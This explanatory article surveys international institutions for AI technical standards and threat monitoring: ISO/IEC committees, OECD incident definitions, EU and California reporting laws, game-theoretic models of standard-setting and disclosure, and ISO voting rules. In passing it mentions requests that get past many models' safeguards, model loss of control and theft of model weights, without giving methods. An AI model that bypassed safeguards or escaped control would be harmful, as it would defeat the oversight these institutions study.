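# International Coordination on Technical Standards and Threat Monitoring for AI: Institutions and Their Limits

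## What are technical standards and threat monitoring for AI?

Setting technical standards and monitoring threats are two of the tasks involved in governing artificial intelligence (AI). A technical standard is a published document in which a recognised body sets out how to build, describe, manage or test something. Threat monitoring is the ongoing collection and analysis of signs that AI systems, or people using them, may cause serious harm.

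Technical standards and threat monitoring both predate AI. Standards bodies set the dimensions of the shipping container in the 1960s, and health agencies were tracking influenza across borders before that. AI creates similar needs because a company can train a model in one country and offer it in most others on the same day. Much of the concern is about advanced models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

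### Technical standards

The usual definition of a standard comes from ISO/IEC Guide 2, a vocabulary published by two private bodies in Geneva, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The US government's measurement agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the same definition. In its *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024), a standard offers rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use, and it needs both consensus and a recognised body's approval. A company's internal safety policy, however strict, is not a standard in this sense because nobody outside the company had to agree to it.

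Guide 2 leaves open whether a standard is mandatory, but in trade law, an annex to the WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* reserves the word "standard" for voluntary documents and uses "technical regulation" for mandatory ones. A voluntary standard can still become binding if, for example, a hospital writes it into a purchasing contract or a parliament writes it into a statute. The European Union (EU) has an intermediate form, the harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the request of the European Commission. A company that meets a harmonised standard is legally presumed to have met the matching parts of an EU law. Either the maker or an outside body then has to check that the standard has been met, which is called conformity assessment.

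AI standards come in roughly four kinds, the most basic of which is a vocabulary. ISO/IEC 22989, published in July 2022, defines terms and concepts for AI so that regulators, engineers and the drafters of other standards use words the same way (ISO/IEC, 2022).

A management-process standard applies to the organisation that makes or uses AI. The leading example is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) describes it as having 38 controls under nine objectives and following the cycle used in quality management, in which an organisation plans measures, carries them out, checks the results and corrects what went wrong. An auditor can certify an organisation against the standard, but *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) points out that it governs whether the organisation has a policy or procedure for assessing impacts, "not what a model does when tested."

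A test method specifies which figures a tester computes and how, but does not set a pass mark. ISO/IEC TS 4213, from 2022, covers the performance of machine-learning systems that sort things into classes. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 medical scans show a tumour. Software that reports "no tumour" every time is right about 990 of them, so its accuracy is 99%, but its recall, the share of real tumours that it finds, is zero. A shared test method prevents two laboratories from testing the same software and publishing 99% and zero.

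A pass mark is a performance threshold. For example, the FIDO Alliance, an industry consortium for sign-in technology, gives its biometric certificate to face and fingerprint recognition products only if they wrongly accept an impostor in at most one of 10,000 attempts. Such a threshold is of little use without an agreed test, and AI has few of these tests. In June 2024, NIST found that only 3 of the 28 published projects and 4 of the 33 in progress at SC 42, the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, dealt mainly with measurement.

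NIST observes that AI systems, unlike telephones, mostly do not need common interfaces to work. This is partly why AI standards have tended to follow products already in use. The standards are meant to define terms, set norms for how organisations govern AI, and let people measure systems in comparable ways. Lane (2026) adopts the same list in *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*.

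### Threat monitoring

Threat monitoring covers four activities that run at very different speeds. The slowest is gathering published evidence, in which experts assess the research and summarize it for governments. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 members from every region of the world, does this for the United Nations (UN). The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and is due to publish a full one in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

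Recording incidents means keeping a list of what has gone wrong, or nearly has. The most widely used definitions come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly wealthy states, and appear in the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. An AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. Four kinds of harm count:

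- injury to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- damage to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. A near miss is therefore a hazard.

The OECD builds its monitor of AI incidents and hazards from news reports. Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, hazards and unrelated matters. The OECD acknowledges that this captures only a subset of incidents and hazards, since events without news coverage are left out. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) groups the reports under 14 themes, including synthetic media, child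 safety and cyberattacks.

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model or system can do, or of how it behaves. For example, a tester might give a model access to a mock company network and see how far it gets in breaking in. Evaluations can reveal a danger before it has caused any incidents. Several governments have set up AI safety institutes, a generic name for government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Some now have "security" or "standards" in their titles instead of "safety".

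The remaining activity is sending urgent alerts to people who can still act on the danger. California created a domestic version in a 2025 law, SB 53. Large developers of advanced models must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, and faster if there is an imminent risk of death or injury, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

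### How each task depends on the other

Incident counts from different jurisdictions cannot currently be compared because each jurisdiction defines incidents differently. The EU's AI Act, as quoted by DLA Piper (2025), defines a "serious incident" as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission's *Article 73* sets out the duty to report these incidents. California's list of incidents includes loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury, and harm from a "catastrophic risk". The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* gives the threshold for that risk as fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose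 AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses "incident" both for events that caused harm and for events that could have, so its definition includes what the OECD calls hazards.

Suppose that, in one year, software built on one advanced model unlawfully rejects job applicants because of their ethnic origin. At a chemical plant, it also opens the wrong valve, but an operator closes it in time. Under the OECD's definitions, the first event is an incident and the second is a hazard. Wei and Heim would count both as incidents. Under the EU's rules, only the hiring case would be a serious incident, and under California's, neither event would count. A minister who compared the official figures might conclude that AI was safer in California, even though only the wording of the laws differed.

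Shared definitions could make counts of AI incidents more consistent, and the OECD's *Name it to tame it* offers its own as a common reference for regulators in different countries. But it leaves each jurisdiction free to decide which incidents and hazards to cover, so the counts may still diverge. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) also propose a common reporting form for the OECD and governments. It has 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, drawn from 88 candidates in four existing frameworks. They argue for adopting it early because countries that first build separate schemes will have to reconcile them later. The OECD has had a similar problem with its own incident monitor. After replacing the monitor's older machine-learning methods with language models in November 2024, it had to start relabelling earlier entries to keep the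 series consistent.

Standards also depend on threat monitoring, because a standard becomes outdated without information about what has changed. ISO/IEC 22989, a vocabulary for AI, came out four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and needed an amendment to add terms for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. Work on the amendment began in May 2024, according to the German standards institute's project page, DIN's *Information technology* (2025). The listing for the European version, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), gives a publication date of March 2027, more than four and a half years after the original.

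Tests become outdated in the same way. A method that scores a chatbot's typed answers does not measure what the same model does once it can run commands on a computer. Someone has to notice the new kind of problem and report it to the committee that maintains the test. However, NIST warns that a standard written ahead of the science may turn out to be "technically incoherent".

### Who does the work

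The bodies involved differ first in who their members are. In an intergovernmental body, the members are states, and delegates speak for their governments. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, and the OECD are both intergovernmental. Any UN member can join the ITU, but the OECD chooses whom to admit.

ISO and IEC are private associations, though they look intergovernmental. Each country has one seat, filled by its national standards body, which may be private, like the American National Standards Institute, or an arm of government, like the Standardization Administration of China. SC 42 has 48 participating members, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). According to the list of officers from ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), the committee has an American chair, and Canada, the United States, Ireland, Japan and China each head a main working group.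 The committee's page at ISO lists the ITU, the OECD, the European Commission and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) among its liaison organisations. The IEEE is a professional association with its own standards arm, where engineers and companies take part directly and countries have no seats.

Europe's two general standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, use the national-seat model at the regional level. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, writes the harmonised standards for the AI Act and also adopts documents from SC 42. Even after adoption, a standard gives rise to a presumption of conformity only once the EU cites it in its Official Journal, as *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains.

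A club is a group of states that admits members by invitation or on shared conditions. The main example in AI testing is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), which was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* lists the Network's ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

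The members of an expert panel serve as individuals. The WTO's rules for its technical expert groups, for example, require this and bar governments from instructing members on the matter at hand. The UN's AI panel is independent in the same way. Such a panel can publish a finding that no government likes, but it cannot commit any government to act on it.

| Body | Who sits in it | Task | Binding force |
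|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC SC 42 | National standards bodies | Standards, mostly on terms and management | None, unless a law or contract requires a standard |
| ITU | UN member states; companies and universities also take part | Standards, including work on media authenticity | None for its AI standards, unless national law adopts them |
| IEEE | Engineers and companies | Standards | None, unless a law or contract requires a standard |
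| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | National standards bodies of 34 European countries | Standards for the EU's AI Act | Voluntary, but a cited harmonised standard has legal effect |
| OECD | 38 member states | Incident definitions and the incident monitor | None for its AI work |
| The Network | Nine countries and the EU | Methods for evaluating advanced models | None |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts in a personal capacity | Published evidence | None |
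| International AI Safety Report | About 100 independent experts, with advisers whom some 30 governments nominate | Published evidence on advanced models | None |
| Frontier Model Forum | Large AI companies | Safety practices, and threat information shared among members | Only what members agree among themselves |

### Timeline, 2017 to 2026

- November 2017: The technical boards of ISO and IEC consider the proposal for SC 42, which holds its first meeting in April 2018.
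- May 2019: The OECD adopts its Recommendation on AI, the source of its definition of an AI system.
- 2020–2021: CEN and CENELEC form JTC 21. NIST dates this to 2020, *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) to June 2021.
- July 2022: ISO and IEC publish the AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989.
- May 2023: CEN and CENELEC accept the Commission's request for standards to support the AI Act, according to *Lost in Vagueness* (2025).
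- July 2023: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI found the Frontier Model Forum.
- November 2023: Governments at the AI Safety Summit in Bletchley Park, England, back the expert review that becomes the International AI Safety Report.
- December 2023: ISO and IEC publish the management standard, ISO/IEC 42001.
- May 2024: The OECD publishes its definitions of incident and hazard.
- August 2024: The EU's AI Act enters into force.
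- November 2024: The Network begins work.
- January 2025: The first full International AI Safety Report appears.
- August 2025: The UN General Assembly creates the scientific panel.
- December 2025: The Network takes its present name, and the United Kingdom becomes its coordinator.
- July 2026: The UN panel releases its preliminary report, and governments meet in Geneva on 6 and 7 July for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance.
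- Late 2026: The panel's first full report is still to come, with publication due in 2027.

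## Why might states be unable to do this work alone?

Any government can write a technical standard, and one with enough money can set up an office to look for AI threats, but the benefits depend partly on other governments. A vocabulary that only one country uses is little help to a company that sells in thirty, and a country that monitors only its own territory relies on people elsewhere to tell it about dangers abroad. Game theory, the usual tool for studying such situations, describes the choices open to each party and how much each party values every combination of choices. Two small games show that agreeing on standards and disclosing threats are quite different problems.

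### Agreeing on a standard

Suppose two states have each drafted a standard for describing AI systems. State 1 has built its laws and testing laboratories around standard A, and State 2 has built its own around standard B. Both would gain from sharing a standard, but each would prefer that the other switch. The first number in each cell is the value to State 1, and the second is the value to State 2.

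| | State 2 uses A | State 2 uses B |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1 uses A** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **State 1 uses B** | 1, 1 | 2, 3 |

Once both states use A, neither gains by leaving. State 2 gets 2, and it would get only 1 if it went back to B alone. The same is true if both use B, so either agreement holds without inspection or punishment. The states still disagree about which standard to adopt, and since the total value is 5 either way, appealing to the common good does not settle the disagreement.

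Both states do worse, though, if they leave the matter open. If they choose simultaneously without consulting each other, the game has one further equilibrium, in which each picks at random and favours its own standard two times in three. They then end up with different standards in five cases out of nine, and each gets about 1.67 on average. Either would have got 2 by agreeing to the other's standard. A forum for settling on one standard therefore benefits even the state that loses the argument. Governments created such forums early. Thompson and Snidal recount that the international unions of the nineteenth century, including the International Telegraphic Union of 1865, from which the ITU descends, dealt mainly with technical matters and standards.

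Governments can adopt some standards without negotiating. In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett gives the example of driving on the right. Gibraltar switched sides in 1929 to reduce accidents in traffic with Spain, and Sweden switched in 1967 for a similar reason. Neither needed a treaty, because each could follow what its neighbours already did. Air travel takes more organisation, because pilots and controllers have to share a language before the aircraft arrives. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets the rules for which languages they use.

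In *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), the political scientist Stephen Krasner examines how states choose between A and B in broadcasting, the radio spectrum, telecommunications and remote sensing (observing the earth from a distance, mainly by satellite). Agreement on A and agreement on B both lie on what he calls the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes at which nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. Krasner argues that states mostly fought over which point on the frontier to choose, and that relative power decided the result. Dividing up the radio spectrum caused little conflict until the 1970s, while it was mainly a matter of avoiding outcomes that nobody wanted. Conflict came when new technologies changed what states wanted and how much bargaining power they had. In broadcasting and remote sensing, states disagreed on basic principles and power was very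 unequal. No shared rules emerged, and the stronger states did as they pleased.

If Krasner is right, a standards committee is a place for bargaining as well as engineering, and clever institutional design will not make up for a weak bargaining position. The committee still matters, since Krasner accepts that all parties would have been worse off without shared rules.

Some standards do not fit the table. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *International "Standards" and International Governance*, distinguish between two situations. Where a product or rule becomes more useful as more people adopt it, states face a coordination game like the one above. Where one party's conduct imposes costs on others, as a polluting factory does, they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does best by letting the others make the effort. Agreeing on an AI vocabulary is a coordination game, but a standard that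 requires months of safety testing before release may be a prisoner's dilemma, since each government might like foreign companies to do the testing while its own reach the market sooner. In that case, the standard would not enforce itself and would need some of the mechanisms that disclosure needs.

### Disclosing a threat

Suppose two states each sometimes discover that an AI model can do something dangerous, such as help a novice break into the controls of a power grid. Both are safer if both disclose what they find. But disclosure has drawbacks, such as losing an advantage or embarrassing a company, and a state that keeps quiet still receives the other's warnings.

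| | State 2 discloses | State 2 stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1 discloses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **State 1 stays silent** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

State 1 does better by staying silent, whatever State 2 does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if State 2 discloses, and 1 instead of 0 if State 2 does not. State 2 has the same payoffs. Both therefore stay silent and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both disclosed. A signed promise to disclose does not change these payoffs, so each state still has a reason to break it.

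Disclosure can become the better choice if the states face this decision repeatedly and each discloses until it catches the other staying silent, after which it never discloses again. Steady disclosure yields 3 in every round, while silence yields 4 once and 1 in every later round. A state then does at least as well by disclosing if it values the next round at least a third as much as the present one, which is a modest requirement.

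That result assumes that other states always find out when a government conceals a danger, but concealment leaves little for them to notice. If *q* is the chance of being caught in any one round, a state must value the next round at no less than 1/(1 + 2*q*) of the present one to keep disclosing. With certain detection, this threshold is the one-third given above. With a one-in-ten chance, it is 83%, and a government that expects to lose office in two years may not be that patient. Unlike an agreement on vocabulary, a disclosure agreement therefore needs some means of checking, such as inspections, independent testing or protection for people inside companies who report dangers.

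The legal duty to report also has to cover the danger in question. When severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) broke out in China, the authorities kept it secret, and within weeks it had spread around the world. Barrett notes in a chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods that the International Health Regulations of the time required reports of only three diseases: plague, cholera and yellow fever. China was bound by the regulations, but they did not oblige it to report SARS. AI rules that require reports only of known kinds of incident could leave the same gap.

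The numbers in the table are assumptions, and different ones could change the game. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) notes that the underlying game is sometimes a prisoner's dilemma but is often a coordination game or a game of "chicken", in which each party hopes somebody else will act but would rather act than see nobody do so. The game here becomes chicken if a state that discloses alone gets help from other countries in fixing the fault, so that disclosing alone is worth 2 instead of 0. Silence is still tempting when the other state discloses, but when the other stays silent, disclosing is now worth 2 and silence only 1. At least one state then has a reason to disclose. Much of the case for inspections therefore depends on how much a lone discloser actually loses, which is an empirical question.

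The political scientist James Fearon (1998) makes a deeper criticism in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*. He argues that it is a mistake to ask whether an issue is a coordination game or a prisoner's dilemma, because almost every agreement involves both. States first bargain over which deal to make and then have to enforce it. Before governments can enforce a promise to disclose AI threats, they have to agree on what counts as reportable, how quickly to report it and to whom. The EU and California already answer those questions differently.

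Fearon's model also implies that the repeated interaction that helps enforce a deal can make it harder to reach. The more the parties care about the future, the easier a deal is to enforce, but the more reason they have to hold out for better terms, since the winner will enjoy them for longer. A standard likely to last twenty years may therefore take longer to agree on than one due for revision in two.

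Still, coordination problems seem easier for states to solve than enforcement problems. In *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation*, Barrett (2016) concludes that states find it relatively easy to coordinate but struggle to cooperate voluntarily or to enforce agreements. This suggests looking for ways to turn an enforcement problem into a coordination problem, for which there is a good maritime precedent.

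Oil tankers used to fill their empty tanks with water for the return journey and then flush the oily water out. From the 1920s, governments negotiated limits on how much oil a ship could release and where, but they could not check what ships did at sea. In the 1970s they required separate tanks for ballast water instead. An inspector can see whether a ship has these tanks, and ports can turn away ships without them. As more ports did so, a tanker without them became less useful to its owner. According to Barrett's chapter for the Task Force, by November 2003 the agreement covered almost 97% of the world's tonnage, and compliance with the tank requirement was perfect.

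For AI, a comparable rule might require developers to keep tamper-resistant records of their safety tests in a common format. An inspector could check for these records much more easily than for a concealed discovery. The comparison is imperfect because separate tanks physically prevent the pollution, whereas a developer with excellent records may still withhold the worrying ones.

### How national efforts add up

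When more than two states are involved, the outcome also depends on how their separate efforts combine. Barrett's chapter treats both standards and the reporting of disease outbreaks as public goods, meaning that one country's use leaves as much for everyone else and nobody can keep others from using them. A state can tax its people to pay for such goods, but there is no world government to tax countries, so each country is tempted to free ride by waiting for others to pay.

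How bad the problem is depends on how states' efforts combine. Suppose three states put in efforts of 9, 5 and 1. The result is 9 for a best-shot good, which depends only on the greatest effort, 15 for a summation good, which adds all the efforts together, and 1 for a weakest-link good, which depends only on the smallest. If the state at 1 moves up to 2, it doubles the weakest-link good, raises the summation good from 15 to 16 and does nothing for the best-shot good. If the state at 9 moves up to 10 instead, the best-shot good improves but the weakest-link good does not change.

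| Type | Result of 9, 5 and 1 | AI task | What the task calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best shot | 9 | Discovering a new danger | One able and willing state, or a shared fund, and a channel for publishing the finding |
| Summation | 15 | Counting incidents | Common definitions, a pooled record and a reason for each state to report |
| Weakest link | 1 | Securing model weights | A minimum standard for everyone who holds a copy, with checks and help for the weakest |

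Discovering a new danger is close to a best-shot task. If one laboratory shows that a certain kind of request gets past the safeguards of many models, others can test for it without repeating the search. A self-interested state will pay for the search alone only if its own benefit exceeds the cost. If a testing programme costs 10 and is worth 12 to one state, 4 to another and 2 to a third, the first state will pay for it and the others will benefit for free. If the programme is worth only 8 to the first state, no state will pay for it alone, even though it is worth 14 to the three together. They then need to share the cost, as European governments do for the particle physics laboratory CERN.

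The fit is imperfect, since discovery is in some respects closer to a sum of each team's efforts. There are many dangers to find, and different teams find different ones. A second laboratory can also check the first one's result.

An international count of AI incidents adds together the reports from each country. Suppose three countries have 9, 5 and 1 reports of the same fault in a medical AI system. The country with one report may take it for an accident, but anyone who sees all fifteen will suspect a defect in the product. The count can begin with a few countries and improve as others join. But each country benefits from the total whether or not it contributes, while bearing all the trouble and embarrassment of its own reporting, so governments that act separately will tend to report too little.

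A treaty can help provide such goods if it changes countries' incentives. Barrett's main example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer. It restricted trade in the relevant chemicals with countries that did not join, and from 1990 it compensated developing countries for the added cost of complying. An incident-reporting scheme could likewise give the full records only to countries that submit their own. That would make the records a club good, available only to members. The scheme would receive more reports, but the world would lose some of the benefit because outsiders could no longer use the records.

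**Securing model weights** is the closest to a weakest-link problem. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and someone who copies them can run the model without its maker's permission. If data centres in three countries hold the same weights, a thief will target the least protected one. But only the places that hold a copy need to be secure, and a developer can keep the weights out of badly protected data centres, whereas no one can choose where a disease spreads. Securing weights may therefore require agreement among a handful of countries instead of all of them.

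Free riding appears to be least severe in weakest-link tasks, even though a single laggard ruins the result. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, had people contribute one after another to public goods of all three types. The results strongly confirmed the theoretical prediction that free riding is least for weakest-link goods and greatest for best-shot goods. Someone who holds back on a weakest-link good feels the loss at once, because the smallest contribution decides the outcome. Only the largest contribution counts toward a best-shot good, so almost everyone can leave the work to somebody else.

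That experiment tested willingness, but states also differ in their means. Barrett finds that in the campaign against smallpox, countries had good reason to eliminate the disease at home once others had done so, but some poor countries could not afford to. Outside help came to about $100 million, for a benefit to the world of some $1.35 billion a year. Only about a third of that help was compulsory, and voluntary contributions trickled in, even when the Horn of Africa was the last place with the disease. An international body for a weakest-link task may thus do more good by paying for guards, equipment and training than by threatening governments. Barrett also doubts that treaties suit such tasks, because states join treaties only if they choose to. The World Health Organization's regulations, by contrast, bind every member that does not explicitly opt out.

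The public-goods framework has limits. Anomaly (2009), in *Why Cooperate?*, a review of Barrett's book of the same name, accepts the three types but objects that Barrett stretches the idea of a global public good too far. Barrett includes the protection of human rights, for example, arguing that people everywhere suffer when they know of abuses. Anomaly replies that people disagree about what counts as an abuse, and that by Barrett's reasoning covering up a massacre could also be a public good. The objection matters for AI because the OECD counts human rights violations as incidents. Most governments will welcome a warning that a model can help to design a pathogen, but a government that uses AI to track dissidents may see no benefit in an international count that includes its own victims.

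### From functions to institutions

Much of the writing on international AI governance starts from a task and asks what sort of institution could perform it. In an early example, *Standards for AI Governance* (2019), Peter Cihon argues that existing standards bodies can bring experts to agreement and spread the resulting standards around the world, and that institutions such as trade rules and purchasing contracts can then give these nominally voluntary standards some force. He also worried that work at ISO and the IEEE centred on market efficiency and ethics, and might neglect the safe conduct of advanced research.

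*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho and colleagues, proposes four international bodies: one to establish scientific positions on advanced AI, one to set norms and standards, one to promote access to the technology and one to reduce risks by promoting safety, according to the summary in Natorski's *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The split makes sense given the kinds of cooperation problem described above. Safety research is largely a best-shot good, so a few rich countries could fund it. Standards for developers' conduct need wide participation and perhaps enforcement. A single body doing both would need the freedom of a research laboratory and the authority of an inspector.

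Functional arguments of this kind help rule out unsuitable institutional models. For example, they give a reason not to copy a climate treaty for a problem that resembles the choice of a railway gauge. They are weaker as predictions, because an institution can be useful and still never be created. Natorski observes that only a few states take an active and continuous part in the most significant international work on AI. States also keep the decisive say in this work, and they produce soft law, meaning commitments without legal force. This is consistent with Krasner's work, since the states with the most to offer a new institution often need it least.

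### When a large market or one leading state is enough

The main argument against new institutions is that powerful actors may do the work without them. In the standards game, State 1 can adopt A, build on it and make clear that it will not switch. State 2 then gets a payoff of 2 if it also adopts A and 1 if it does not, so it follows without any negotiation.

Companies regularly set technical standards without going through formal bodies. The QWERTY keyboard became a standard in much of the world without any industry group voting on it. In AI, Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a shared way of connecting models to outside tools and data, in November 2024. OpenAI and Google announced support for it within six months, much less than the four and a half years that the formal bodies need to update their AI vocabulary for Europe.

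A government with a large market can influence products sold in other countries. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the EU's influence of this kind the "Brussels effect", after the seat of the EU's main institutions. A company must follow EU rules to sell in the EU. If making a separate version for other markets costs more than it saves, the company follows the same rules everywhere, and people in Brazil or Canada get a product built to European law. *The Brussels Effect* (2020) sets out the conditions for this: a large market, the capacity to enforce rules, the will to make them strict, customers who cannot easily move elsewhere and a product that is costly to divide into versions.

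The case for relying on one leading state is also strong for best-shot goods. Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) describes these as goods that states can supply alone or in small groups, and Anomaly's review mentions satellite navigation and a system for diverting asteroids. Researchers in the United States, for example, developed polio vaccines with American money for American patients, and the whole world now uses them. A state with a first-rate AI safety institute might similarly discover and publish most new dangers, which would spare everyone else years of negotiation.

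This reply is largely right for vocabularies, file formats and interfaces. Any reasonable shared choice is better than none, and a quick choice by a big company may be better than a slow one by a committee. But latecomers have to accept the leader's terms, and a poor choice can stick. The economist Paul David, whose work Barrett cites, considers QWERTY an example of a standard that survives even though everyone would gain from a change.

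The Brussels effect is less reliable for the safety of advanced models. It should work for duties that shape a model during training, because training a second model for other markets would be very expensive. It should work poorly for anything a company can switch on in one country and off in another, such as a label, a content filter or a duty to report to the authorities. It also gives the EU little influence over a model that a company uses only in its own laboratories abroad, or that a foreign army builds for itself. And it needs one market to be clearly in the lead. If two large markets each commit to their own standard, expecting the other to give way, both standards persist. Europe and North America kept different television standards for decades, partly because a manufacturer may earn more in a smaller market with less competition.

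A leading state is also more likely to do work that serves its own needs than work that mainly serves others. Rich countries paid for polio vaccines because their own children caught polio, but they have spent far less on diseases that only the poor catch. Barrett's chapter for the Task Force quotes an estimate that 10% of global research funds in 2000 went to the 90% of the disease burden that fell on the world's poorest people. Similarly, an American institute has good reasons to test whether a model can help attack American banks, but weaker reasons to test whether it gives dangerous medical advice in Amharic. Even where a capable state would benefit from acting, it may not act. If two or three states could do the job, each may prefer to let another pay. Harrison and Hirshleifer found that this free riding was greatest for best-shot goods.

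Summation and weakest-link tasks are even harder for one country to do alone. It can collect foreign news reports, but it cannot compel foreign hospitals to report faults or guard another country's data centres without that country's consent. Even in discovery, a leading country solves only part of the problem, because it may keep a finding to itself for the reasons that make disclosure a prisoner's dilemma. Nor can it use its own laboratory, however good, to learn what a rival government has found in a model that outsiders have never been able to test.

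## How is an international AI standard made, and what force does it have?

States send experts to a committee, which debates the text of a standard for years. The finished standard binds nobody until a buyer or a government requires it. ISO and IEC took more than three years to write ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI inside an organisation. India then adopted it word for word, while the European Commission ruled that it was not a suitable way to comply with the AI Act.

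### From proposal to publication

ISO and IEC follow a common rulebook, the *Directives, Part 1*. The current edition (ISO/IEC, 2026) took effect on 5 October 2026 (ISO, 2026).

A standard begins as a proposal, often from a national standards body or from the committee itself. The proposer justifies the project, nominates a leader for it and supplies a first draft, or at least an outline. The committee's participating members, the countries that have signed up to vote and contribute, then have 12 weeks to vote, and two thirds of those voting must agree to start. In a committee as large as SC 42, at least five members must also promise experts to do the work, so as many as 43 of its 48 participating members may later vote on a text they did not help to write.

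Experts write the draft in a working group, where the project leader must set aside any national position. Countries then send comments until the committee's leaders judge that there is consensus. ISO and IEC define this as general agreement without "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. Consensus does not require unanimity, and the leaders decide which objections count. At a meeting in Versailles in October 2024, for example, Germany and the United Kingdom objected to a proposed template for documenting the ethical implications of an AI application. The committee sent the proposal to a ballot anyway, according to the resolutions of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024).

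Once there is consensus, all national bodies vote on the draft in a stage that ISO and IEC call the enquiry. If the draft passes but still needs technical changes, it goes to a final vote, during which nobody may alter the technical content.

ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2020* (2020), dated 7 September, lists 42001 among the newly started projects. The AI Standards Hub, a British information service, gave 2 January 2023 as the last day for public comments on the enquiry draft. The final draft from ISO/IEC (2023) is dated 22 September 2023, and the standard came out on 18 December.

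| Stage | What happens | Time under the 2026 rules | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Participating members vote on whether to start | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair agrees | Under way by September 2020 |
| Preparatory | Experts write a working draft | Until they reach consensus | 2020–2022 |
| Committee | Countries comment on one or more drafts | 8 to 16 weeks per draft | 2020–2022 |
| Enquiry | All national bodies vote | 12 weeks | British comments closed in January 2023 |
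| Approval | All national bodies vote on the final text | 6 weeks | Final draft of September 2023 |
| Publication | Staff correct errors and issue the standard | Up to 6 weeks | 18 December 2023 |

Voting explains little of the delay. Publication came 171 weeks after the business plan. One round of comments, the enquiry and the final vote take 26 weeks at today's default lengths. Most of the remaining time presumably went into drafting and answering comments, since a committee has to respond to every one. Shorter ballots would therefore save only a few months.

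The 2026 rules limit drafting time instead. ISO and IEC now cancel any project that has not reached the approval stage within 36 months, though a full international standard can get one extension of up to a year. ISO/IEC 42001 would have needed that extension, because its final draft came slightly more than three years after the business plan.

### Counting the votes

For an enquiry draft to pass, at least two thirds of the votes cast by participating members must be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast may be against. The final draft must meet the same thresholds. Material from the Japanese Standards Association also gives these thresholds for the previous edition.

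Suppose 30 participating members vote, 21 for and 9 against, and no other country votes. Support is 70%, above the required two thirds, but opposition is 30%, above the permitted quarter, so the draft fails.

When only participating members vote, the two-thirds test is redundant, because a draft with no more than a quarter of votes against it has at least three quarters in favour. The test matters when other countries vote too, because it prevents countries that took no part in the work from carrying a draft that too few participating members support. For example, if the participating members split 20 to 11 in favour and 15 other countries all vote for the draft, only 11 of the 46 votes, or 24%, are against it. The draft still fails, because only 65% of the participating members support it.

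Abstentions do not count, and neither do votes against the draft that come without technical comments. If two of the nine opponents in the example had given no technical reasons, the tally would have been 21 to 7, with exactly a quarter against, and the draft would have passed. A country that objects for political reasons therefore has to find technical ones for its vote to count. This rule puts countries with few AI engineers at a disadvantage, since they may dislike a text but have no one who can write a technical objection to it.

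If a draft fails, the committee can revise it and vote again, go back to collecting comments, turn it into a technical specification, or abandon it. A technical specification is a lesser document for subjects that are still developing, and needs only a two-thirds majority of participating members.

### Two other models: the ITU and the IEEE

The ITU gives governments more control. Companies and universities can propose text, but member states decide on matters with policy or regulatory implications, and any one of them can block a text by opposing it at the final meeting. The ITU has a quicker procedure for more technical matters, in which a text can pass without a vote if nobody raises a substantive objection during a four-week call for comments.

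At the IEEE, the voters are individual engineers or organisations, depending on the project. A draft passes only if at least 75% of the balloting group return a ballot and at least 75% of the votes for or against are in favour. The 21-to-9 draft, with 70% approval, would fail here too.

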